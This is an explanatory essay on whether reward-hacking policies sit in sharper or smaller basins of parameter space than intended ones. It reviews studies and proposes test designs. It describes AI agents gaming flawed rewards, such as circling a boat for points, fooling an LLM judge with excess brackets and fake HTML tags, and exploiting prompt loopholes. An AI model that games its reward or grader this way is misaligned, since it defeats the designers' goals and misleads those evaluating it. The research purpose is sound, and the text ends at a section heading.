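# How to test whether reward-hacking policies occupy smaller regions of parameter space than intended ones

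## What does it mean to say that exploits occupy smaller basins?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward that should track what its designers want. Reward hacking occurs when the program finds a way to earn the reward that they did not want. Some researchers think that, among all the possible settings of a neural network's weights, those that exploit a faulty reward lie in sharp, narrow regions, while those that do the intended task lie in broad, flat ones. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking "often corresponds to sharp optima", and they built a training method on that idea. Others have given reasons to expect the reverse. It is hard to decide between these views partly because "smaller" can mean several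 things, and evidence for one meaning is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### A boat that does not race

The usual example of an exploit comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that, instead of finishing the race, turned in a large circle in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared.

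In this example, the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is a neural network whose behavior depends on a long list of numerical weights, written w. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in an episode (one play of the game); some set-ups discount the return, so that later rewards count for less. The agent trains on the proxy reward, which here is the points for targets. The true reward measures what the designers wanted, a quick finish, and they use it only for evaluation. Intended and exploit policies both earn a high proxy return, but an intended policy does so by racing well, while an exploit policy fails the race.

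*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that, over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of the two is constant, so almost all proxies are hackable. But knowing that a proxy is hackable doesn't tell an experimenter which policies to count as exploits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds two conditions for deciding this. The proxy must be reasonable to begin with, because optimizing an unrelated reward is expected to go badly, and a policy counts as a hack if its true reward falls below a threshold. Without a threshold, an experimenter could wait until after seeing the geometry to decide whether a boat that finishes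 the course but makes long detours for extra targets is an exploit.

### The surface on which both policies sit

Imagine a space with one dimension for each weight of the network. Every point in this parameter space is a complete setting of the weights, hence a policy, and every policy has some expected return R(w). Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, turn the return upside down and work with the regret,

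G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R_max is the best return that any setting of the weights achieves. If both terms refer to the proxy reward, G(w) is the proxy regret. It forms a surface over parameter space, and the best policies lie on its floor. The true reward has no influence on the shape of this surface. It only tells the experimenter which points on the floor to label as exploits.

The basin of a solution w* is the connected region of weights around w* in which proxy regret stays below a stated threshold c:

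B(c) = the connected part of { w : G(w) < c } that contains w*.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of definition for image classifiers, with training loss (the error that training minimizes) in place of regret and a cutoff of 0.1. Some authors instead use "basin" to mean all the starting points from which training runs downhill into a given low region. That set is better called a catchment. A low region and its catchment can differ greatly in size, as when a wide valley drains into a small pond.

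Sharpness is the rate at which proxy regret rises under small changes to the weights. One common version takes the worst change ε of length at most ρ:

S(w*) = max G(w* + ε) − G(w*), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Ackermann and colleagues estimated a quantity of this sort by trying 32 perturbations of the weights and keeping the largest loss of return.

Volume is the size of the basin. If straight lines from w* reach every point of it, and r(u) is the distance to its edge in direction u, then in a network with n weights

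V = ωₙ × the average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions u,

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The exponent n does most of the work. With a million weights, a basin that is 1 percent wider in every direction has about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume. Huang and colleagues make the same point about their classifiers, whose good and bad basins look only moderately different in width when plotted.

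The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes how the volume shrinks as the threshold c tightens. For small c, V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician explains that λ is k/2 where the surface near a solution looks like a sum of k squares. If only eight of ten weights appear in the sum, the other two can change without affecting it, and λ is 4 instead of 5. A lower λ means more freedom of this kind and more volume at small thresholds.

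### Sharper, smaller, rarer

The statement that exploits occupy small, sharp regions usually combines three claims: exploit solutions are sharper, meaning they have higher local curvature; their basins have less volume; and training therefore ends in them less often. The inference to the third claim relies on unstated assumptions.

A sharper solution can occupy a larger region. For example, in a model with just two weights, x and y, regret might be x² + y² near one solution and 100x² + 0.0001y² near another. The second solution is a hundred times sharper in its steepest direction, but the area where regret stays below c is ten times larger, because the flat direction more than makes up for the steep one. Inferring that a sharper solution occupies a smaller region therefore requires assuming that the other directions do not compensate, which is a substantial assumption in a network with millions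 of them. λ does not track sharpness here either. It is 1 for both surfaces because each is a sum of two squares, and the coefficients do not affect it.

To infer from a region's size how often training will find it, we have to assume that training lands in regions in proportion to their volume. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition under which this would roughly hold. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, follows a slope estimated from random batches of data, so its steps are noisy. If that noise were constant over time and equal in all directions, SGD would act like a sampler from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that weighs each setting of the weights by its fit to the data and its prior probability. Its chance of landing in a minimum would then be proportional to a quantity that increases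 with both the minimum's fit and its breadth. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider the strong form of this assumption "likely false" for real networks, but they find it plausible that a weaker form holds when comparing whole basins, ignoring what happens inside them.

The best evidence in favor comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues typically trained between ten thousand and a million networks per set-up and counted how often each function appeared. The counts closely tracked each function's estimated share of parameter space, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size and optimizer. However, the experiments used supervised learning on binary classification, and they measured each function's total share over every place in parameter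 space where it occurs, whereas a single basin is only one of those places.

An exploit can have smaller basins than the intended behavior and still occupy more volume in total, if those basins are numerous enough. Suppose the intended behavior has one basin of volume 1,000 and the exploit has 10,000 scattered basins of volume 1. If training reached each basin with probability proportional to its volume, it would end in the exploit ten times out of eleven. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) raises this possibility to explain why, in two of its tasks, SGD-style training settled in minima that were smaller than others on the same loss surface.

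Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between a basin's size and how often training reaches it, because an agent's actions determine what data it sees next, while a classifier sees the same data whatever mistakes it makes. A boat that never enters the lagoon is never rewarded for circling there, however wide the basin for circling may be. Elliott and colleagues come closest to a theory of this link, but they leave open how their idealized learner relates to where SGD runs actually stop. How often training reaches a policy therefore has to be measured by counting runs, and a low count is weak evidence that the policy's basin is small.

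### The claim in one sentence

With those distinctions in hand, the version worth testing is this:

> On the proxy regret surface, at equal proxy return, exploit policies have a higher λ or a smaller local volume than intended policies.

Scherlis and Belrose use "local volume" to mean the amount of parameter space around a solution, under a stated measure, that stays within a stated tolerance of it. The measure can be ordinary volume or the probability distribution from which the experimenter draws the initial weights.

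The "or" is there because volume and λ can rank two basins differently. Suppose one basin's volume shrinks as c² and another's as 0.01c, where c is the tolerance. The first has the higher λ, and it is smaller at every tolerance below 0.01 but larger at every tolerance above it. Experimenters should therefore say beforehand which quantity will decide, since a finding that exploits have higher λ and larger volume at the chosen tolerance would be informative but would not confirm a single simple claim.

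The phrase "at equal proxy return" matters just as much. In the theory that Elliott and colleagues extend to reinforcement learning, an idealized learner that has seen n episodes prefers, roughly, the region with the lower value of

n·G + λ·log n.

When two policies have equal regret, the first term cancels and the learner favors the simpler policy, the one with lower λ. When their regrets differ, the first term dominates as n grows. For example, if one policy's λ is lower by 10 but its regret is higher by 0.01, the learner favors it up to about 9,100 episodes and favors the other policy after that. A difference in where training ends up could therefore be due only to a small difference in regret.

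By this standard, the boat race illustrates reward hacking but is a poor test of the hypothesis, because circling and racing don't have equal proxy loss. Google DeepMind (2020) pointed out that the points for targets had changed the optimal policy from racing to circling, and OpenAI's agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Circling has the lower proxy loss, and racing may not be at a minimum at all. Exact ties seem possible in other cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score from a flawed grader.

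### Why exploits might be fragile

Exploits might occupy smaller basins because a hack seems to depend on getting something odd exactly right. The boat, for example, has to arrive just as the targets reappear. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small language model on school mathematics, with a second language model as the judge, the unregularized model learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. Presumably a slightly different mess of brackets would have fooled it less. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly traces hacking in image generation to reward models that are "inherently sharp" and that small adversarial changes can mislead. However, that sharpness is in the reward model, which leaves open whether the policy's own basin is sharp as a result.

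Ackermann and colleagues try to derive that link. They consider a policy that chooses a mean action and adds random noise. If its return barely changes when the weights shift, then, under smoothness assumptions, the proxy reward cannot jump much between the similar actions that the policy is likely to take. If the true reward also changes only gradually between similar actions, the proxy is wrong wherever it jumps, and the more often the policy visits such places, the less accurate the proxy must be on the policy's behavior.

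This argument shows that steep places in the reward are inaccurate, but the hypothesis needs the converse, that inaccurate places are steep. A reward model that likes long answers can be wrong over a wide area where the reward changes only gradually. The paper concedes that its method could even cause reward hacking if a proxy had flat but incorrect maxima, though its experiments did not show this happening.

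*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) provides some indirect support. In its experiments, larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward, which sometimes dropped suddenly. When agents had finer control over their actions, proxy reward stayed about level while true reward fell. We would expect this pattern if exploits required precision, but also if more capable agents were simply better at searching. And even if exploits are hard to find, the regions they occupy aren't necessarily small.

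Supervised learning offers an analogy. Huang and colleagues found that classifiers deliberately "poisoned" during training, so that they fit their training data but fail on new data, have far smaller basins than ordinary ones. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on transformers, the architecture behind language models, in which a solution that memorized its training tasks had a higher estimated λ than one that generalized, which suggests a smaller basin. If exploits resemble memorized solutions, their basins should be small too.

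It is far from obvious that exploits resemble the bad solutions that fit wrong labels, and a result from Fan and colleagues complicates the analogy. They trained some classifiers of handwritten digits on a small part of the data and others on much more, then measured all of their basins on the loss surface of the small part. The classifiers trained on more data generalized far better but had smaller basins, so a small basin doesn't always indicate a bad solution. In both cases, the solutions with smaller basins seem to have had to fit something that the measured loss leaves out, either wrong labels or thousands of additional digits. For reward hacking, this suggests asking which policy has to meet requirements that the proxy leaves out. Often that will be the intended policy, which has to satisfy the proxy and also do the job.

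### Why exploits might be simple

The opposing argument rests on how networks turn weights into behavior. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues report that, among functions that fit the same training data, the probability of drawing a given one at random varies over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and simple functions dominate. If an exploit is simpler than the task, it should occupy a larger region of parameter space, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

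Many exploits look simpler than the intended task. Driving a boat in a circle, for example, takes less steering than racing it around a course with other boats. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues illustrate this with a simple misaligned solution in a broad basin beside a complex aligned solution in a narrower one. They argue that a heuristic that meets the designers' specification on most training inputs can need fewer effective parameters than a faithful implementation with all its edge cases. In their illustration, the misaligned solution also has a somewhat higher loss, so it is favored only while data are limited. If the two solutions had equal proxy return, the misaligned one would not have this disadvantage.

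Elliott and colleagues have numbers for reinforcement learning. They trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid, where the cheese lay in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else, and estimated λ as the policy passed through three stages in 25 runs:

| Policy | Mean estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | about 28 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese on the way if possible | about 126 |
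| Goes straight to the cheese | about 329 |

The crude policies have a much lower λ, as the simplicity argument predicts. But the reward was correct, so none of these policies exploits a flaw in it, and each policy in the table also earns more than the one above it. The figures show that λ rises with a policy's intuitive complexity, but they include no comparison between policies with equal return.

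The two arguments are compatible, because a policy can be both simple and fragile. The boat's circle, for example, is a short loop that needs good timing. But the hypothesis depends on how the network stores the behavior, and a behavior that fails when its actions change slightly may still survive changes to the weights. A language model that puts nearly all its probability on one peculiar string of brackets might still produce that string after a sizable disturbance to its weights, even though the judge would reject any other string. Basin size quite possibly varies among exploits too. Padding an answer might occupy a wide basin, and abusing a one-frame glitch a tiny one. The question would then need a separate answer for each kind of exploit.

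A test that could tell these possibilities apart needs:

- an environment in which ordinary training reaches both the exploit and the intended behavior, with a threshold of true reward, fixed in advance, to sort them;
- sharpness measures that keep their value when someone rescales the weights without changing the policy;
- an estimate of λ, with checks that the estimator works on policies of this kind;
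- a direct estimate of local volume at stated tolerances, since λ describes only the limit of very small ones;
- equal proxy returns, and equality in whatever else could alter the geometry, such as the architecture and the length of training;
- enough independent training runs, each from its own seed, the random number that fixes a run's initialization and sampling;
- a statement, written before any measurement, of which results would support the claim, which would refute it, and which would settle nothing.

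## What have geometric studies of reward hacking measured so far?

No published study seems to have trained both exploit and intended policies, matched them for proxy return and compared the regions they occupy. In the closest work, some researchers track how the landscape around a model changes as it becomes an exploit policy. Others start from a well-behaved policy and search nearby for an exploit with equal proxy return. The argument that exploits are sharp comes mainly from the first group and builds on a theorem unrelated to reward hacking.

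### Flat weights and steady actions

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a policy in a flat part of parameter space copes better when something disturbs its actions. Call a policy flat to radius E if its return stays exactly the same under every weight change of length up to E. Call it robust to radius Δ if its return stays the same when a disturbance of length up to Δ alters its actions. Their proposition is that a flat policy is also robust, with

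Δ ≤ ‖J‖·E + a term of order E²,

where J, the Jacobian, records how fast the policy's average action changes with each weight. The reasoning is that a small weight change moves the action a little, so if the weight change costs no return, neither does that movement of the action.

However, the inequality gives an upper bound on Δ, and a guarantee of robustness needs a lower bound. ‖J‖ measures how strongly the action responds to the weights in its most responsive direction. Suppose a weight change of length 1 can move the action by 10 in one direction but only by 0.1 in another, and the policy is flat to radius 0.5. The action can then move by 5 in the first direction without lowering reward, but flatness guarantees this only up to 0.05 in the second. How much robustness flatness provides therefore depends on how the network maps weights to actions, which can differ between two equally flat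 policies.

Lee and Yoon compared PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a version that adds sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM computes each update at a nearby setting of the weights where the return is worse, which steers training away from narrow peaks. In a simple navigation task, the PPO agent took the shortest path, through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the SAM agent kept a safe distance from them. Under the hypothesis, an exploit would resemble the path through the gap, because it would earn a high reward but leave no room for error.

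The main experiments used three simulated robots and five seeds. SAM reduced the largest curvature (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives) by a factor of 55 on HalfCheetah, 27 on Walker2d and only 1.6 on Hopper. Adding noise to HalfCheetah's actions reduced its return from 4,758 to 1,469 with PPO, and from 6,523 to 4,949 with SAM. But the SAM policies also had higher returns before any disturbance, so the comparison doesn't control for return, and part of the difference may come from better training.

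None of these policies exploits a flaw in its reward. The experiment closest to reward hacking added random noise to the reward during training, which reduced PPO's return on HalfCheetah by 1,132 points and SAM's by 540. But noise that averages to zero favors no behavior in the long run, whereas a policy can exploit a loophole in a proxy because the proxy is wrong in the same direction every time.

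### From steady actions to an accurate proxy

Ackermann and colleagues build on this result in the argument sketched earlier, which has three steps. They first relax the definition of flatness, so that the return may drop by up to ℓ within radius E. They then assume that the noise Z around the policy's mean action is Gaussian with a fixed spread, that the weights can move the mean action in every direction, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most β per unit of distance between actions. Under these assumptions, the slope of the proxy reward at the mean action is at most

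g = ℓ/D + βD/2 + β × (the average length of Z),

where D is the radius within which the policy is robust in Lee and Yoon's sense, again allowing a drop of ℓ. For a given D, a smaller ℓ means a gentler slope.

The second step concerns pairs of actions that the policy might choose in the same situation. Call a pair steep if the two actions are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. When K/δ is larger than g, a steep pair can occur only if the noise throws at least one of the actions farther than r = (K/δ − g)/β from the mean. Hence

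P(steep pair) ≤ 2 × P(‖Z‖ > r).

The true reward enters in the third step. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions. Two actions within δ of each other can then differ by at most Lδ in true reward. If K is larger than Lδ, the proxy exaggerates the difference in every steep pair. The paper expresses this error as Bradley-Terry loss, the usual yardstick for reward models, which measures how badly a model predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer. Compared with a perfect reward model, steep pairs add at least

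2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P(steep pair)

to the loss, where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and one pair in ten steep, this comes to about 0.013. For comparison, guessing by coin flip gives a loss of 0.69.

A policy with many steep pairs must therefore be both sharp and badly scored. But a policy can be sharp for other reasons, and then nothing about its proxy follows from the argument.

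The argument also doesn't cover proxies that are wrong without being steep. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their training method, gradient regularization (GR), "may inadvertently favor flat but incorrect maxima", and that monitoring the gradient during training could then be misleading, though they know of no proxy with such maxima.

The assumptions also fit language models poorly, because a language model chooses among strings of text and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two strings. The paper suggests measuring distance in meaning, but the answers "42" and "43" are close in meaning and only one of them may be correct, so the true reward can change abruptly between nearby answers. Ackermann and colleagues concede that one could describe reasoning tasks this way. The case for language models therefore has to rest on experiments.

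### Sharpness along a training run

In their paper, Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness directly only on a summarization task. They trained a model with a billion weights to write summaries of Reddit posts that a reward model would score highly, and used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, which they periodically replaced with the current model. At each checkpoint, they estimated sharpness from 32 random perturbations of the weights.

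After each replacement, the proxy reward climbed quickly and the norm (length) of the gradient spiked. Once the reward had leveled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss all declined. This fits the theory, but almost any quantity that settles late in training would have correlated with these three.

Thirty-two random perturbations also provide little information about the worst direction. Suppose that, in a network with a million weights, the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. A step of length ρ in the worst direction raises the loss by 500ρ², while the largest increase from 32 random steps of that length is usually less than 0.01ρ². The estimate therefore reflects typical sensitivity more than worst-case sensitivity. That may be acceptable for comparing the sizes of regions, since a basin's volume depends on all directions, but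 it differs from the largest curvature that Lee and Yoon report.

The clearest hacking occurred in the school mathematics experiment, for which Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on a set of problems called GSM8K. In one version, a rule checked the answers. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion weights saw the correct solution and graded the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers compared training without regularization, training with the usual penalty for straying from the initial model (the KL penalty), and training with GR, which penalizes the squared gradient norm. Accuracy on test problems was as follows:

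| Training | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| GR | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

The larger model became far worse at mathematics when trained with the judge and no regularization. GR also raised accuracy by three or four points when a rule checked the answers, so some of its benefit may have little to do with hacking. But the gains with the judge were 20 and 66 points, too large to be explained by generally better training. Results for the smaller model are averages over three seeds, while those for the larger model come from single runs.

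The smaller model's gradient norm rose as it began to fool the judge. The rise is good evidence that the model had found a steep way up to higher judge scores, but it does not show whether a fully trained exploit would settle somewhere sharp. A gradient measures slope, and the slope at the top of a smooth hill is zero however pointed the hill is. A large gradient shows that the model has not yet reached a maximum, or that the estimate is noisy.

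Sharpness might also increase during training for reasons unrelated to hacking. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies SAM to language models trained with rewards from automatically checked answers, describes reward maximization alone as driving ordinary training toward sharper minima. If so, models with higher reward will tend to be sharper, whether or not they got it by hacking. In the judge experiment, the unregularized model reached a higher judge score than the regularized ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hacking from the effect of higher proxy return.

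The paper also uses "reward hacking" broadly. In an unregularized run on MATH, a set of harder problems, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent. Ackermann and colleagues count this as hacking because the model neglected difficult questions to collect reward on easy ones. But a rule checked the answers, and the model still mostly solved the problems it had always solved, so this behavior would hardly count as an exploit under a threshold on true reward.

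This study tracks sharpness during training but does not compare finished policies, so it does not test the hypothesis. A test would train some models until they settle into an exploit and others until they settle into the intended behavior, then measure the sharpness of both at the same proxy return.

### Hacking in spite of flatness

If exploits are sharp, training that seeks flat regions should avoid them. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on another exploit. A model with 3 billion weights was trained on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and its true reward was measured on prompts without the loophole. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.19 with ordinary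 training, compared with 0.39 and 0.44 with GR and SAM, the two methods that seek flat regions. After two passes, it was 0.00 for all three.

Flatness-seeking training therefore delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. (The conference listing for Ackermann and colleagues' paper is titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but the paper's own title has "Mitigates", which fits this result better.) This result is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that pushing a policy toward flat regions is enough to keep it away from exploits. It is less evidence against weaker versions, because the comparison did not measure how sharp the final policies were, and the push may have been too weak.

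Deng and colleagues propose a different geometric explanation, based on the direction in which the weights move. For each weight matrix, they computed the total change since the start of training and extracted its leading singular direction, roughly the direction that accounts for most of the change. They compared this direction at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with reward hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

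The hacking run therefore changed direction more, but this measurement describes the path of training, not the size of the region it led to. The ordinary run reached its high proxy reward at around step 50, between the two checkpoints, and a model that first learns some mathematics and then learns to use a loophole would probably change direction whatever the size of the region it was heading for. A model that switched from one honest method to another might do the same.

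The remedy was to restrict updates to directions learned from a short period of training on clean data, which kept the true reward at 0.51 or above after two passes. This worked in practice, but it depends on having clean data. The paper describes the study as preliminary, and the direction measurements appear to come from one clean run and one hacking run.

### Sharpness in the reward model

The sharpness in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* is that of the reward model, measured in the space of images. For each generated image x, the measure is how far the reward r can fall when the pixels change by an amount ε of length less than ρ:

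S₁ = the average of r(x) − min r(x + ε).

Kim and Sim tracked S₁ while fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one reward model, and scored the images with two other models of human preference. S₁ correlated with these scores at −0.80 and −0.67, so images tended to score lower when the reward around them was sharper. These correlations were measured over the course of training, where both quantities may drift for separate reasons. The two other models are also only proxies for what people want, and the human evaluation had 17 participants.

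S₁ doesn't use the generator's weights, but Kim and Sim do perturb them in their proposed training method, and find that this helps. In one comparison, the full method, which perturbs both images and weights, raised one of the independent preference scores from 0.03 to 0.53. But it also raised the score the generator was trained on from 24.9 to 32.0, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from avoiding a hack and how much from better optimization.

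### An exploit close to the intended policy

The work closest to a comparison at equal return is *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026), which studies how many different solutions lie near a single trained network. It was not designed to test whether exploits are sharp. The method starts from the trained network, called the anchor, and looks for directions in parameter space along which performance hardly changes. It takes a small step along those directions, corrects any loss of performance with a few steps of gradient descent, and repeats. The researchers can steer this walk toward a property they choose.

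For reinforcement learning, they held an estimate of the return roughly constant and steered toward policies that act as differently as possible from the anchor. The estimate reuses recorded episodes. It averages

(π_new(a|s) / π_anchor(a|s)) × A

over the recorded situations s and actions a, where π is the probability that a policy chooses the action and A describes how much better than average the action turned out. Because a changed policy gets into different situations, the method regularly records new episodes.

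One test case was a small version of the boat race on a five-by-five grid. The track is a square loop with four arrow tiles. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The true return counts net clockwise progress. The known exploit is to step off an arrow tile and back onto it repeatedly.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues trained ten agents with different seeds on the true return, and all ten learned to circle the track. Using each trained policy as a starting point, they then moved away from it while holding the proxy return roughly constant. The final policies fell into two clusters, and the three that differed most from their starting points were exploits that made no net progress around the track.

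The walk could get there because circling the track and stepping back and forth earn the same proxy reward per step. The loop has eight tiles, and arrow tiles alternate with plain ones. A full lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps, and stepping off an arrow and back on earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps, so both strategies earn half a point per step. Any mixture of them does too, because a boat on an arrow tile can go forward or back, and either way its next step can take it clockwise onto an arrow. The probability of going forward can therefore fall from 1 to 0 without changing the proxy return, while progress around the track falls to zero.

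If a basin is a connected region of low proxy regret, then the intended policy and the exploit share one here, however strict the threshold, as long as the network can represent the mixtures between them. It then makes no sense to ask which policy has the smaller basin. Researchers could still compare measurements taken close to each policy, or divide the shared region by what its policies do.

The experiment shows that some exploits lie close to intended policies in weight space, but not which of the two takes up more of that space. The researchers steered the walks toward policies that behave differently, so the walks could find a small region of exploits as readily as a large one. The proportion of policies that became exploits, three out of ten, depends on how far the walks went and how they were steered, so it is not an estimate of a share of volume. The walks also all started from the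 intended behavior rather than from exploits.

The same group also steered a simulated four-legged robot's policy through weight space until its actions differed substantially, and its return held steady. When they instead moved the weights in random directions far enough to change the actions by the same amount, the return fell by more than half. Policies that behave differently but achieve the same return can therefore lie close to the original policy and still fill only a tiny part of the weight space around it.

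A policy close to an intended one may also be an improvement rather than an exploit. In another task, an artificial fly followed a plume of odor to its source. The anchor surged upwind into the plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent. The walk led to a policy with a similar return that tracked the plume's edge instead. When the wind changed direction partway through, the new policy reached the source more than twice as often as the anchor. It also succeeded on some episodes with sparse odor or noisy wind where the anchor had failed every time. Walking along a surface of equal return can therefore lead to a better policy or to an exploit, and the training reward does not distinguish between them.

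Huang, Ostrow and colleagues say they trained their boats on the true return because an agent trained on the proxy finds the exploit by itself. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The two behaviors earn the same proxy return, so if training tends to end in larger regions, the exploit's region would seem to be the larger one. But the exploit's two-step loop is also easier to find by chance than an eight-step lap, and even the agents trained on the true return learned to lap only after the researchers adjusted the discount on later rewards. The paper doesn't report how often agents trained on the proxy learn each behavior.

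### How close each study comes to a direct test

In the comments on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a LessWrong post, one reader doubted that hacking is generally a more brittle strategy. The reader argued that hacking is not a natural category with respect to the reward function, so it would be surprising if something as simple as sensitivity to weight changes could distinguish it. Someone in the discussion also suggested testing this by measuring the reward around solutions that hack and comparing it with the reward around others.

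None of the five studies has directly compared the sizes of the regions occupied by reward-hacking and intended policies with equal return. Elliott and colleagues estimated λ for several kinds of policy in a gridworld, but they used a correct reward. The table rates each study on the requirements for a direct comparison, where "invariant" means unaffected by rescaling the weights.

| Study | Both policies trained | Same surface | Matched return | Invariant measure | Several seeds |
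|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | Partly: follows models as they change | Yes, within each run | No | No | Three for some accuracies, not for sharpness |
| Lee and Yoon | No exploit | Yes | No | No | Five |
| Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, boat race | No: steering produced the exploits | Yes | Approximately | No measure of size | Ten |
| *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* | Partly: follows a model as it changes | No: measures images, not weights | No | No measure of the weights | No |
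| Deng and colleagues | Yes | No: measures a path | No | No measure of size | No: one run of each kind |

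## Which environments let training reach both the exploit and the intended behavior?

A direct comparison needs exploit and intended policies from the same training process, but the environments best known for reward hacking tend to produce only exploits. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of small grid games for testing safety, including the boat race described above. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, using 20 seeds for each, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. On average, agents trained with either algorithm collected a high proxy return but made little progress around the track.

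Measuring the basins of these agents would not test the hypothesis, because there would be no intended policies to compare them with. A researcher could obtain intended policies by other means, such as a different reward, a larger network or human demonstrations, but each could change the geometry differently.

The lack of laps also doesn't show that lapping has a small basin. A run ends in a behavior only if the agent tries it, can carry it out, and keeps doing it, and the size of the basin mainly affects the last of these. If agents try lapping in 1 run in 50 and keep doing it 9 times in 10, fewer than 2 runs in 100 will end in laps, even though few runs that enter the basin leave it.

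Differences in competence cause a similar problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the boat race into a text game for language models. When they trained a model with 7 billion weights on the visible reward, it settled on the exploit, with a proxy return of about 22 and a true return near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which they did not train on the game, lapped the track and earned a proxy return of 24.07 and a true return of 48.42. The two behaviors earn similar proxy returns, but Qwen3 has more than 30 times as many weights as the smaller model and a completely different training history, so we couldn't attribute a difference in λ between them to the exploit.

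### What the environment has to provide

An environment suited to the test should have these properties:

- The same algorithm, starting from the same initial weights or the same random way of drawing them, ends in the exploit on some seeds and in the intended behavior on others.
- The best exploit policy and the best intended policy earn the same proxy return, so that both lie on the floor of the regret surface.
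- A rule based only on the true reward sorts the finished policies before anyone measures their geometry. It should leave a gap in the middle, so that half-and-half policies get no label.
- A dial shifts how often training ends in each behavior.
- A second version of the environment has the loophole closed and is otherwise the same.

A setting that changes how often training produces the exploit helps the experimenter collect enough of both policies, since 2 exploits and 98 intended policies make a poor sample. It also allows a test of whether frequency tracks basin size. If changing the setting raises exploits from 10 percent of runs to 90 percent while the measured basins stay the same, then the frequencies reflect something other than basin size. Elliott and colleagues have such a setting in their cheese game, where they choose how often the cheese lies in the corner.

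However, changing the game also changes the regret surface, because regret is an average over the episodes the game produces. It is safer to vary only what the agent learns from, or to measure every policy on the regret surface of one chosen version of the game.

### Working through the boat race

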